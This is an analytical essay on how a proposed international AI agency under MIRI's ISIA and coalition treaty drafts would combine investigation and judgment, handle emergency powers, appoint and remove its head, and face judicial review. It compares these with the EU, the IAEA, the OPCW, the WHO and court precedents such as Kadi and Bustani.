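The European Commission itself investigates companies, decides whether they have broken EU competition law and fines them. One danger is that officials who have spent years building a case will want to win it. Combining the roles can also let unrelated interests influence a decision. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly delayed a fine on Google for several days because its trade commissioner was worried about negotiations with Washington. It then fined the company €2.95 billion. A separate inspectorate would not have been responsible for trade policy.

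The Commission has several internal safeguards in competition cases. Its officials must send the company a written statement of the charges and let it see the evidence in the file. The company can reply in writing and ask for a hearing, run by a hearing officer from outside the investigating team. Other officials may review the case as critics, national competition authorities give an opinion, and the 27 commissioners take the final decision together. The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

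Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for companies that supply general-purpose AI models. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. If the company breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores such a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. A panel of independent scientists can warn the office about a dangerous model. That warning can lead to an inquiry, but the panel has no vote on the result.

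The case for combining the roles is strongest for AI. The people who tested a model would understand the evidence better than a political council, and they would not have to wait for the council to debate a summary. Combining the roles also makes it clearer who is responsible. When action stalls at the IAEA, inspectors can blame the board and the board can blame the Security Council, whereas the Commission, which holds both roles, is responsible for its own failures.

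The Commission can still be slow. It opened a formal case over Google's shopping search in 2010 and did not fine the company until 2017. Many of its internal safeguards also depend on things an international agency may not have, above all a court that both sides obey. Without such a court, the hearing officer and the critics would be questioning their own employer's decisions.

### Where the coalition draft merges the roles

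Scher and colleagues let their Executive Council both propose and approve challenge inspections. The council can base a proposal on analysis from the technical body, and any state can request an inspection if it has credible information about dangerous AI activity. Once both council members agree, the inspected state must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.

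As in the ISIA draft, the inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors, so neither can fill the team with its own agents. But the draft does not stop the inspected state from rejecting every candidate until the 24 hours have passed. The technical body must keep lists of approved inspectors. These lists would help if states could not change them after an inspection is requested.

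The draft also keeps the ISIA's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year for each state, which the council can change only by consensus. A flat cap protects large countries more than small ones. Twenty visits would reach only a small share of the AI sites in the United States but could cover every large cluster in Estonia several times.

The roles merge further after the visit. The council decides whether a state has broken the agreement, chooses from the same penalties that the ISIA's board can impose, and reviews any Protective Actions that members take. The technical body prepares documents for the council and can recommend how to resolve a dispute. Its staff also supervise training runs and can order pauses.

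| Task | IAEA | Chemical Weapons Convention | European Commission | Coalition draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collects evidence | Inspectors | Inspectors | Commission officials | Technical body, and American and Chinese intelligence services |
| Decides on a breach | Board | Executive Council | Commissioners | Executive Council |
| Imposes consequences | Mainly the Security Council | Conference of all members, or the Security Council | Commissioners | Executive Council, or individual states through Protective Actions |

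Even the verification equipment could become a means of enforcement. Chips might carry mechanisms that let the Executive Council disable them remotely if it could not verify that their owner was complying. This would be quick and would avoid sending anyone to destroy a data centre. But it would also let the council punish a state without finding a breach.

Suppose American intelligence reports a hidden chip cluster in Indonesia, and China agrees to an inspection. American and Chinese officials receive the results, and their governments then decide whether Indonesia has broken the agreement and what it must give up. Indonesia can dispute the evidence, but only before those two governments.

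The draft's confidentiality rules also conflict. Inspectors must give the council only information relevant to the agreement, but the technical body must pass everything to the United States and China, including inspection results. This reverses the one-way rule that followed UNSCOM. Sharing the same data may be fairer between two rivals that already spy on each other, but a third country would be opening its data centres to two foreign intelligence services.

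The commentary says that the council could escalate its recommendations to the UN, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's council can. But the United States and China have vetoes on the Security Council as well, so escalation would not give a third state a more independent judge and could not lead to a penalty against the United States or China.

Scher and colleagues set short deadlines, such as five days for an accused state to explain itself, hoping that states would wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions. A fully separate chain on the IAEA's model would probably be too slow for that. The technical body could still have a fixed group of investigators who collect evidence and take no part in approving runs or proposing penalties. An outside panel could then decide within a few days whether the evidence shows a breach, and the council would choose the response. The two governments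 would keep control over penalties but would have to give up the power to decide the facts.

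## Emergency powers, terms and removal of the agency's head

A panel that took a few days to judge the evidence might be too late to stop a training run that had nearly finished. A thousand H100 chips at full speed could perform 10²⁴ operations, the most either MIRI draft normally allows, in about 12 days. Both drafts therefore let the Director-General change certain rules immediately and seek approval afterwards. How easily this power could be abused depends on the limits the treaty sets and on who can appoint and dismiss the Director-General.

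### Why the drafts let one person act

The main reason is that AI methods improve unevenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress in one step. After another discovery like that, a developer could use less than 10²⁴ FLOP to build a model that would previously have needed seven times as much. The agency would have to lower the limit to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP to be equally cautious, and it might have little warning.

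This is a good reason to act quickly, but a weak reason to let an official's decision stand for a month. The ISIA board can vote on a technical change after 24 hours, so it could take over the decision within days. Delegates might want longer to consult their own experts, but the board could extend the change for a week or two while they did.

### What the 30-day clause allows

The emergency clause in the ISIA draft, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, works in four steps:

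1. The Director-General concludes that "inaction poses a security risk".
2. The Director-General may then immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that the treaty covers, or the boundaries of restricted research.
3. The change remains in force for 30 days.
4. It then lapses unless the board approves it.

The trigger for emergency powers is a weak safeguard because the draft does not define a security risk, and the Director-General alone judges whether one exists. MIRI regards almost any advance towards more capable AI as dangerous, so a Director-General who shared its outlook could find a risk at any time.

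The clause also lets a Director-General either tighten or loosen the rules. A Director-General might raise a threshold, for example, after a government claimed that it urgently needed a stronger model to defend its computer networks. About 4,000 H100s at full speed could perform 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, ten times the normal limit. The higher threshold would then lapse, but the model would still exist. Drafters could prevent this by limiting emergency changes to those that tighten the rules.

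The article does not stop the Director-General from reissuing the same order on day 31. A majority of the board could refuse to approve each order and could try to forbid the next one under its general duty of oversight, but the article does not make such an instruction binding. Recalling the Director-General is a surer remedy, but it takes two thirds of the board. If that means two thirds of all 15 members, six who support the Director-General could block a recall, and the restriction could continue indefinitely without majority approval.

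The article does not require the Director-General to give reasons or compensate anyone harmed by a mistaken order. A company renting 10,000 chips at, say, $2 an hour each would lose about $14 million in 30 days if it could not use them for anything else. Paying such claims would make the agency more careful, but officials with a small budget might then hesitate to issue a necessary order. States could avoid that hesitation by paying claims from a separate fund.

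The agency's power to pause training runs has no time limit, which creates a larger loophole. After a lowered threshold lapsed, the Director-General could still pause every run above it by citing a worrying result from one of them. The 30-day limit will do little to restrain the Director-General unless it also covers pauses.

The coalition draft copies the clause but requires the United States and China to agree before a change can last more than 30 days. Reissuing an order would be much harder, because either government can veto a decision of the technical body. The draft does not make clear whether they could use that veto during the first 30 days. The general rule on vetoes suggests that they could, but the emergency clause allows the change to "remain in effect for thirty days". If a veto is allowed in that period, the country whose laboratory caused the alarm could cancel the emergency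 measure within minutes.

### The usual limits

National constitutions and international organisations have developed six common limits on emergency powers:

- A *defined trigger* lists the facts that must exist before an official may act.
- *Expert advice* exposes the official's judgement to people who do not work for the agency.
- *Written reasons* give the board, and later a court, something to check.
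- *Automatic expiry* ends a measure unless somebody acts to keep it.
- *Confirmation by a stricter vote* makes each extension harder to win.
- *Later review* establishes whether the measure was justified and what the agency should change.

Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority and later ones need 60 per cent. *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), by the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, proposes a steeper scale, in which the required share rises every two months to 60, 70 and then 80 per cent. On the ISIA's board, Ackerman's scale would require eight votes for the first extension, then nine, 11 and 12.

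Rising vote thresholds suit short crises better than lasting ones. If a new training method permanently made the old compute threshold too high, a few states could eventually restore it by withholding their votes. An AI agency might do better to let emergency orders expire under these rules and let its board adopt permanent changes through the ordinary procedure, with notice and time for objections.

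### How the WHO declares an emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, uses several of these limits. Its International Health Regulations, which governments rewrote in 2005, define a *public health emergency of international concern* as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The Director-General decides whether to declare one, after these steps:

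1. The Director-General consults the government of the affected country.
2. An Emergency Committee of outside experts, which should include one nominated by that government, gives its advice.
3. The Director-General weighs this advice along with the scientific evidence, the risk of international spread and the likely disruption to travel.
4. The WHO announces the decision together with the committee's views.

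The WHO then issues temporary recommendations, for example on travel, which expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. Governments are free to ignore these recommendations, whereas the ISIA's head could issue binding orders with far less procedure.

Time limits have worked poorly when the Director-General can keep renewing the recommendations. Under the regulations, recommendations may not continue beyond the second annual meeting of the WHO's members after the declaration. Yet the WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still renewing its recommendations in 2025. Polio remained a real danger, so this was hardly a seizure of power, but it shows how renewal can become routine despite a time limit.

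The WHO's amended health regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. According to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025), they let the WHO declare a "pandemic emergency", its new highest level of alert, if a virus threatens to cross borders and strain health systems and other conditions are met. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, says the amendments give the WHO no new powers. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the Director-General can make a new kind of declaration but still cannot order a government to close its borders. The Council of the European Union (2025) invited EU members to accept the amendments without reservations. The United States, which was already leaving the WHO, rejected them.

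The best-known dispute over a declaration concerned mpox, a viral disease that spread to dozens of countries in 2022. When the Emergency Committee met in July, its members opposed a declaration by nine to six. Some opponents feared that it would stigmatise gay and bisexual men, who made up most of the patients. Two days later the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency anyway. He was the first head of the WHO to do so without the committee's endorsement.

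If the committee had held a veto, the WHO could not have made this declaration. The committee had also delayed an earlier one, during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It advised against a declaration three times before supporting one in July 2019, after more than 1,600 deaths, and Tedros followed its advice each time. Experts can therefore make either of the two errors, and the WHO's practice of consulting them without being bound by their advice seems sensible. An AI agency's head would need a stronger justification for overruling the experts, because the resulting order could shut down a laboratory.

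The WHO's Director-General appoints the Emergency Committee, and during the 2009 swine flu pandemic the WHO kept most of its members' names secret to protect them from pressure. Critics later pointed to links between some flu experts and drug companies. The WHO now publishes the names. An AI agency's expert panel would probably include former staff of AI laboratories, so it should disclose its members' interests before it gives advice.

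### Urgent inspections at the IAEA

The IAEA divides its emergency powers between its head and its board. The Director-General can ask for a *special inspection* if the information a state has provided is inadequate. The board can call on the state to take "essential and urgent" action without delay, even if a dispute is already under way. The state has a legal duty to comply, but the agency cannot enter by force.

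In February 1993, Hans Blix, then Director-General of the International Atomic Energy Agency, used the special inspection procedure to seek access to North Korea's two suspected waste sites. The board backed him the same month and gave North Korea a month to comply. Within weeks, North Korea instead announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had accepted inspections. The agency later chose not to demand a special inspection in Syria, although Syria refused return visits to the site of the destroyed reactor. An emergency power is hard to abuse if a determined state can defy it, but the agency's head may also hesitate to use it.

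### The EU's emergency article

Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", especially when there are severe problems with energy or other supplies. The Commission proposes the measures and the Council decides by qualified majority. The European Parliament, which normally shares the power to make laws, has no vote.

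The Council used the article in 2022 to reduce demand for gas after Russia cut supplies. The rules were due to last one year, but the Council extended them for another and then replaced them with voluntary guidance in 2024. This is a fairly good example of an emergency power that ended.

Recent uses of Article 122 have been more controversial. In May 2025 the Council relied on it to create a €150 billion loan programme for buying weapons. The Parliament supported the programme's aims but sued the Council that August, arguing that the article did not justify excluding Parliament from the decision. The question is whether a long-term programme can count as an emergency measure when governments have had years to see the threat coming. Negotiators could raise the same objection to emergency limits on AI.

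In December 2025 the Council used the article to keep about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets frozen indefinitely. The EU's sanctions on Russia otherwise need unanimous renewal every six months, so Hungary or Slovakia could have ended the freeze with a veto. Both voted against the new measure but were outvoted. Russia's central bank challenged it in the EU's General Court early in 2026. Supporters had good reason to fear that one government would release the money, but they used an emergency power to replace a regular unanimous vote with a majority decision that had no end date. An AI agency's members could do the same if its emergency clause required fewer votes than its ordinary rules.

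| Limit | ISIA draft | Coalition draft | WHO declaration | EU Article 122 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | Vague | Vague | Yes | Vague |
| Outside expert advice | No | No | Yes, but not binding | No |
| Written reasons | No | No | Committee's views | Yes |
| Automatic expiry | 30 days | 30 days | Three months, for recommendations | No |
| Stricter vote to extend | No | Yes, both members | No | No |
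| Later review | No | No | Sometimes, by experts | Yes, by courts |

### When emergency powers become permanent

In *International authority and the emergency problematique*, Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) studies organisations that suddenly exceed their usual powers in a crisis. He calls this an "authority leap", in contrast to the slow growth of a bureaucracy's tasks. The organisation takes on functions that belong to others, interferes with the rights of those it governs and defends both as necessary.

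His main cases come from three organisations. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime. Many of the duties it imposed came from a 1999 treaty that only a minority of states had joined. Colombia was then on the Council, and its deputy ambassador recalled the mood by asking, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" The Council issued similar general laws on weapons of mass destruction in 2004 and on foreign fighters in 2014.

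The WHO went beyond its existing powers in 2003 during the outbreak of SARS, a new lung disease that killed 774 people. Under its rules at the time, it could publish information about an outbreak only with the affected government's approval. It nevertheless warned travellers to avoid parts of China and Canada, and publicly criticised China's response. Most governments considered this a success, and the 2005 International Health Regulations made many of the new powers permanent.

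In the euro crisis, the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF imposed detailed economic conditions on countries that needed loans. Greece had to submit economic bills to them for review. EU governments later amended a treaty to allow a permanent bailout fund with strict conditions.

Kreuder-Sonnen calls the tendency of emergency powers to persist a ratchet, and explains it mainly by who benefits. International organisations rarely take emergency powers against the wishes of their strongest members, so the members best able to reverse the change have little reason to do so. Voting rules that require unanimity or a large majority also make the new powers hard to remove, and courts often defer to officials who claim to know more about the danger.

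Opponents have partly reversed some expansions of international organizations' authority. After 2001, the Security Council froze the assets of terrorism suspects without giving them a way to challenge the evidence. Governments, lawyers and the EU's top court objected, and the Council gradually accepted limits. The WHO's handling of swine flu also led to restrictions on its authority. In E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the outcome depends on which side can convince others that the measures were or weren't proportionate. Defenders do better while a crisis seems severe and the measures seem to work, but critics gain ground once the danger has faded or if the measures violate individual rights.

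The theory helps explain why the Council kept its power to legislate but had to soften its sanctions, even though powerful states supported both. But its evidence is limited. *Emergency powers of international organizations*, the book that develops it, rests on six case studies, and Kreuder-Sonnen chose the cases in his 2019 article to show that the pattern exists, not to measure how often it occurs. It is also hard to judge how severe a crisis seemed at the time without being influenced by what happened next.

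If he is right, emergency limits on AI training could easily become permanent. The danger would not visibly fade, since MIRI expects it to last for decades, and the costs would fall mostly on companies and governments. Restrictions on research might meet more effective resistance, because an overnight change could make a scientist's work illegal. The 30-day clause counters one cause of the ratchet. Under the ISIA draft, those who want to keep an emergency change must win a vote, whereas states that wanted to end the Security Council's terrorism rules would have to win a new vote and avoid a veto.

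Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, in *Securitization and emergency governance in global health*, warn that emergency powers also make it easier to treat further problems as security threats. They suggest containing such powers through institutional limits as well as by challenging claims of danger in debate. Institutional limits would suit an AI agency, because its members might have little chance of disproving a secret warning but could still insist that an emergency order based on it expire.

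### Appointing the head and limiting the term

Both MIRI drafts give the Director-General a four-year term, renewable once. The ISIA's board appoints and recalls the head by a two-thirds vote, without consulting the assembly. The Chemical Weapons Convention also sets a four-year term, renewable once, but its council recommends a candidate and the conference of all members makes the appointment. The IAEA has no term limit, and Hans Blix led it for 16 years.

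An eight-year limit stops one person from accumulating too much influence, but the possibility of renewal gives states leverage over the head during the first term. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for the IAEA's Mohamed ElBaradei, who had challenged its claims about Iraq's nuclear programme, but it found little support and gave way. The coalition draft would make such pressure more effective because either government could refuse reappointment. A Director-General who ordered a pause at an American laboratory in the third year would know that the United States could veto their reappointment in the fourth.

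A single longer term would remove that incentive. The president of the European Central Bank, for example, serves eight years and cannot be reappointed. Only the EU's top court can remove the president, for serious misconduct or inability to do the job. The bank's own governing bodies must apply to the court, so the accusers do not decide the case. The drawback is that a merely poor leader is harder to replace.

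### The removal of José Bustani

Neither MIRI draft lists the grounds for recalling a Director-General or provides for a hearing. The removal of José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat and the OPCW's first head, shows what can go wrong. Member states had renewed his appointment by acclamation in 2000, a year early, for a term ending in May 2005. In February 2002 the United States asked him to resign, accusing him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and damaging staff morale.

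Bustani refused, and in March the United States proposed a motion of no confidence in the 41-member council. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained. It failed because substantive decisions need two thirds of all council members, or 28 votes. The United States then called for a special session of all member states, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. Bustani said the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. He has also said Washington wanted to stop his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, because inspections there would have weakened the case for war.

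He complained to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that its head was not a staff member and that his dismissal was a political decision beyond the tribunal's reach. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232* of July 2003. It held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even if it has political motives and comes from an organisation's highest body.

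The judges found that the special session was properly convened but that the official reason for the dismissal, a "lack of confidence", was extremely vague. They reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that this protection would mean little if member states could end the appointment whenever they liked. Grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after the accused had presented a defence to an independent and impartial body. Because Bustani had no such protection, the tribunal set aside his dismissal. It did not decide whether the United States had abused its power or what its real motive was.

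The ILO Administrative Tribunal awarded José Bustani, the ousted head of the OPCW, the pay he would have earned until May 2005, minus what he had already received on leaving, along with €50,000 in damages and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW already had a new head. The OPCW had to pay, rather than the government that had campaigned against him, so the ruling established a principle but did little to deter a rich state from doing the same again.

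An agency based on the ISIA draft might be more vulnerable. Its treaty would expressly allow recall, whereas Bustani could argue that the Chemical Weapons Convention gave nobody the power to dismiss him. The draft also does not specify whether recall requires two thirds of all board members or only of those voting. Under a rule that ignored abstentions, the failed motion against Bustani would have passed by 17 votes to five. A dismissed head might also have no tribunal to appeal to, because the draft does not name one. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, dealt with that problem in 1999 by adding a clause to its head's contract that gave the ILO tribunal jurisdiction.

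Stronger protection against removal carries a risk if the agency's head also holds emergency powers, because a fair hearing takes time and a reckless official could keep issuing orders during it. The treaty could let a simple majority of the board suspend the Director-General's emergency powers immediately, but require written charges, an independent hearing and a two-thirds vote for dismissal. The board could then stop dangerous orders within a day without being able to dismiss an honest official as quickly.

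## Courts that can annul an agency's decisions

Removing a bad Director-General does not cancel their earlier orders. A company or state that believes an order is unlawful needs a court outside the agency that can annul the order (declare it void). National courts regularly annul their own governments' decisions, but very few courts can annul those of an international organisation.

### Why most courts cannot hear the case

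International organisations usually have immunity in national courts, so judges must reject claims against them unless the organisation agrees to be sued. Immunity helps prevent governments from using friendly judges to escape an agency's orders, but it can leave people without any remedy. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. The UN refused to compensate the victims. In 2016 an American appeals court held that the UN was immune even if it had broken its treaty duty to provide a way of settling such claims.

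The exceptions to immunity are narrow. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Finance Corporation, a World Bank lender, did not have absolute immunity from a claim by Indian villagers over a power plant it helped finance. American courts can hear claims about international organisations' commercial activities, as they can for foreign governments. Lower courts still dismissed the case because the conduct took place mainly in India. An order to pause a training run would be regulation rather than commerce, so this exception would probably not help an AI company. The agency's own staff might have more success, because many organisations accept an employment tribunal like the one that ruled for Bustani.

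No one can sue an international agency at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, because only states can be parties to its contentious cases, which end in a binding judgment. Both states must also have accepted the court's jurisdiction, and of the Security Council's five permanent members, only Britain still accepts it in general.

### The routes that remain

The UN General Assembly, the Security Council and some agencies can ask the ICJ for an *advisory opinion*, a non-binding answer to a legal question. These opinions can still change what an organisation does. In 1959 the UN's new maritime agency elected a safety committee that had to include at least eight of the largest ship-owning nations, but it left out Liberia and Panama, which ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage. The ICJ advised in 1960 that the committee was unlawful. The next year the agency dissolved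 it and elected another that included both countries. A state that lost a seat on an AI agency's board could benefit from a similar opinion, but only if enough other states agreed to ask for one.

Some treaties provide for arbitration between the organisation and a member. Under the IAEA's standard inspection agreement, the state and the agency each choose one arbitrator, those two choose a third, and the tribunal's decision binds both sides. A state can arbitrate over how inspectors behave, but the agreement excludes disputes over the finding most likely to hurt the state, which is a board finding that the agency cannot verify the state's nuclear material, and over any action the board takes because of it.

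The UN's civil aviation treaty lets states appeal to the ICJ against the aviation agency council's rulings on disputes between members. This avoids the rule against suing organisations because the opposing party is another state. In September 2025, Russia appealed against the council's finding that it had broken the treaty in the 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17.

The best-known appeals followed a dispute that began in June 2017, when Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. Qatar complained to the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization. The four states replied that the real dispute was about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism, which the council had no power to judge. The council rejected this objection in June 2018, and they appealed to the International Court of Justice. In July 2020 the court dismissed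 the appeals and held that the council could hear the case. It added that it could review future decisions better if the council gave its reasons. The states ended the closure in January 2021, before the council had ruled on whether it was lawful.

The ICJ took two years to settle a preliminary question in the Gulf appeals. Under the aviation treaty, an appeal suspends most council decisions until the court rules. An AI agency with the same rule could not stop a dangerous training run, because the developer's government could suspend the order by appealing.

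A closer model is the Seabed Disputes Chamber, where international judges can hear complaints against the International Seabed Authority from states and from mining companies with contracts. A state may argue that the authority exceeded its jurisdiction or misused its powers, but the judges may not replace the authority's discretion with their own. China and Russia have joined the convention that created the chamber, so they have accepted in principle that judges can review an international agency's acts. The United States has not joined. The chamber has little record of deciding complaints against the authority, and its first ruling, in 2011, was an advisory opinion.

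WTO panels judge whether a member government's tariffs or rules break WTO agreements. Although people often describe the panels as an international court for trade, nobody can ask them to annul an act of the WTO itself. This was true even before the Appellate Body collapsed.

### How the EU's courts review decisions

The EU has the most developed system of this kind. Its General Court hears most challenges from companies and individuals, and either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under the EU's treaties, judges can annul a decision on four grounds:

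- The institution had no power to take it.
- The institution broke an essential procedural rule, such as the duty to give reasons.
- The decision breaks the treaties or another rule of law, including fundamental rights.
- The institution misused its powers, which means that it acted for a purpose other than the stated one.

The last ground comes closest to the idea of abuse, but it is hard to prove because the applicant needs objective evidence of what officials wanted. A company that suspects political motives will usually do better by challenging the agency's evidence or procedure.

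Member states and the main EU institutions can challenge any binding EU act. A company can challenge a decision addressed to it, or one that affects it directly and sets it apart from everybody else. The deadline is two months. In 2021 the Court of Justice refused to hear families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji who argued that EU climate targets were too weak. The court reasoned that climate change affects everyone in some way. A similar rule at an AI agency would let a laboratory challenge a pause but would stop members of the public from challenging a decision to let a dangerous training run continue.

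The Court of Justice of the EU's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* (2026) shows how slow and difficult these cases are:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average length of a case closed in 2025 | 16.0 months |
| Average length of a competition case that ended in a judgment in 2025 | 32.5 months |
| Requests for interim measures granted in 2025 | 1 of 39 |
| Requests for a faster procedure granted, 2021 to 2025 | 11 of 96 decided |
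| Appeals that overturned all or part of a General Court ruling, 2021 to 2025 | 171 of 948 |

The 16-month average counts a series of 404 nearly identical pension cases as one. A competition case that went to appeal could last about four years if the appeal took the Court of Justice's average of 16.7 months (Court of Justice of the EU, *Judicial statistics 2025*, 2026).

The statistics sort completed cases by subject and length but not by winner, so they do not include a success rate for annulment actions. The Court of Justice corrected the General Court in about 18 per cent of the appeals it closed, but that figure does not measure how often annulment actions succeed, and the Commission or Council may have benefited in many of those cases.

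Bringing a case does not suspend the decision. An applicant can ask for *interim measures*, a temporary order that applies until the judgment, but must show a plausible case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm. The judges then weigh this harm against the public interest. Financial loss rarely counts as irreparable, because the court assumes that it can be compensated later. The only request that succeeded in 2025 concerned public procurement. PISM's *Russian Elites Challenge EU Sanctions* notes that most applicants who ask the court to suspend their sanctions also fail.

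Winning may not end the matter either, because the institution can adopt a new decision with the same effect. The General Court upheld a challenge by the Russian businessman Dmitry Pumpyanskiy to his EU sanctions in June 2024, but the Council had renewed them, and he had to win again in April 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Appeals by three members of Pumpyanskiy family upheld by General Court*. In the second case, the judges found too little evidence that he met the criteria (WorldECR, 2025). Roman Abramovich lost his first two cases. The Council extended his sanctions twice more, and he then challenged those extensions too (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026).

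A court can do less when the rule itself is broad. *CJEU Rulings on Restrictive EU Measures against Russia* (Pingen, 2025) summarises a June 2025 case in which the General Court rejected a challenge to EU sanctions brought by Alfa-Bank, a large private Russian bank. The Council could sanction companies in sectors that provide substantial revenue to the Russian government, so it did not have to prove that the bank had helped the war directly. The MIRI drafts allow a pause when monitoring shows "worrisome" capabilities or behaviours. A court would have difficulty finding any pause unlawful under that word, so a precise trigger would help both the judges and the board.

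### Fines on AI companies

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act gives the Court of Justice of the European Union *unlimited jurisdiction* over fines on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. Judges can therefore reassess the amount themselves and reduce or increase a fine as well as cancel it. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so no court has yet ruled on one.

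The case of the chip maker Intel shows how this power works in competition law, and how long the process can take. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014, but the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017, and the General Court annulled the fine in 2022. The Commission then fined Intel €376 million for the part of its conduct that the judges still found illegal. In December 2025 the General Court reduced that fine to about €237 million.

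Delay matters less for a fine, since a company can usually provide a bank guarantee and pay only if it loses. It matters far more when the agency requests that a model be restricted or withdrawn, as the AI Act also allows. A company could probably ask the court to annul such a request, but only on the four ordinary grounds, and users might have moved to a competitor's model before the court ruled.

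### The Kadi judgments

The EU's courts have also reviewed decisions that began outside the EU. In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people linked to Osama bin Laden. The EU froze his assets by copying his name into one of its own regulations. Nobody showed him the evidence, and he asked the EU's courts to annul the regulation as it applied to him.

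The lower court, now called the General Court, dismissed his case in 2005. It reasoned that the EU had no choice about the names, so reviewing the regulation would in effect mean reviewing the Security Council. Under the UN Charter, a state's duties to the Council prevail over its other treaties. The court would check only for breaches of the few rules that no treaty can override, such as the ban on torture.

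The Court of Justice reversed this in September 2008. It held that no international agreement could remove the EU's basic guarantee that judges can review EU acts for breaches of fundamental rights. Its ruling covered only the EU regulation, so the Security Council's resolution kept its force in international law. The judges accepted that warning Kadi before the freeze would have let him move his money. But the EU had given him no reasons afterwards, so he could not defend himself or obtain proper judicial review. They also found that the freeze unjustifiably restricted his right to property. The court annulled the measure but left it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

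The Commission obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, invited Kadi's comments and kept his assets frozen. The General Court annulled this second measure in 2010. In July 2013 the Court of Justice upheld the result and ruled that the EU authority, not the accused, must prove that at least one of the stated reasons has a sufficiently solid factual basis. The judges found that none of the allegations against Kadi met this test. The UN had removed him from its list in October 2012, after a review by the sanctions Ombudsperson.

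The Kadi judgments show that a national or regional court can protect someone from an international body's decision without overruling that body. MIRI's drafts place most duties on states, which would have to pass their own laws against unapproved training runs. A French AI company might therefore persuade a court to annul the French or EU measure that enforced an agency order. But a company in a country with weaker courts would have no such protection, so the order would apply unevenly.

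The conflict could also become dangerous. France would still have to obey the agency's order even if a judge had annulled the law enforcing it. Under the coalition draft, another state could take Protective Actions if it had credible evidence that a French company was training a prohibited model. The judges in Kadi risked a legal quarrel with the Security Council, but a court that allowed a training run might expose a data centre to attack. A court within the treaty system would be safer, because its ruling would bind the agency and every member.

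### Disputes under the AI drafts

None of the three treaty texts for limiting AI development creates a court that can annul the agency's decisions. In the ISIA draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, an accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours, and the board decides the dispute if the state's explanation does not settle it. The coalition draft uses the same procedure, but its two-member council decides.

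Both procedures are designed for complaints by one state against another, and the agency is not a state. A government that believed the technical body had wrongly paused a run would have no one to accuse, except under the coalition draft. There it could accuse the United States or China, whose inspectors must approve each run, but the accused country would then help decide the case. The aviation treaty, by contrast, bars council members from voting on disputes they are party to.

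The commentary by Scher and colleagues cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent and notes that it encourages states to take suitable disputes to the ICJ. Their own article omits that step. Including it would help only a little, because the convention requires both states to agree to the referral, and the ICJ still could not hear a case against the agency. The convention also lets the OPCW's governing bodies ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, with the UN General Assembly's permission. MIRI's drafts could copy that clause without delaying any order.

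Protective Actions need outside judges more urgently, because the council would be reviewing attacks by its own members. Both drafts require it to review whether each action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted, and courts often apply tests like these.

Miotti's compute-cap treaty leaves the method of settling disputes more open. It asks states to use negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice under Article 33 of the UN Charter, which lists mediation, arbitration and courts among the options. Two states could therefore choose a strong tribunal, but an accused state could prefer to keep negotiating for years. The treaty's dispute article does not cover complaints against the future agency. States could still add an appeals court when they negotiated the agency's founding treaty, and by then they would know better which powers the court had to control.

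### Secret, technical and urgent cases

A court might struggle to review an AI agency's decisions properly, because the evidence against a training run would often be secret. One answer is the procedure in the 2013 Kadi judgment, under which the judges see all the evidence that the authority wants to use and decide whether security really prevents disclosure. If it does, the authority might give the accused a summary. The General Court's rules also allow judges to consider some security evidence that they withhold from the other side. British courts use a similar procedure, in which a lawyer with security clearance sees the secret material and argues for the accused, but usually cannot discuss it with the accused afterwards.

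Judicial review works only if governments trust the judges. An AI agency would get much of its secret evidence from national intelligence services, which might refuse to let foreign judges read it. Under the Kadi test, the agency would then probably lose, even if the evidence was good. EU sanctions cases avoid much of this problem because the Council relies mostly on public sources, as PISM explains. An AI agency could reduce the problem by using intelligence only to choose where to inspect and basing its orders on what its own inspectors find.

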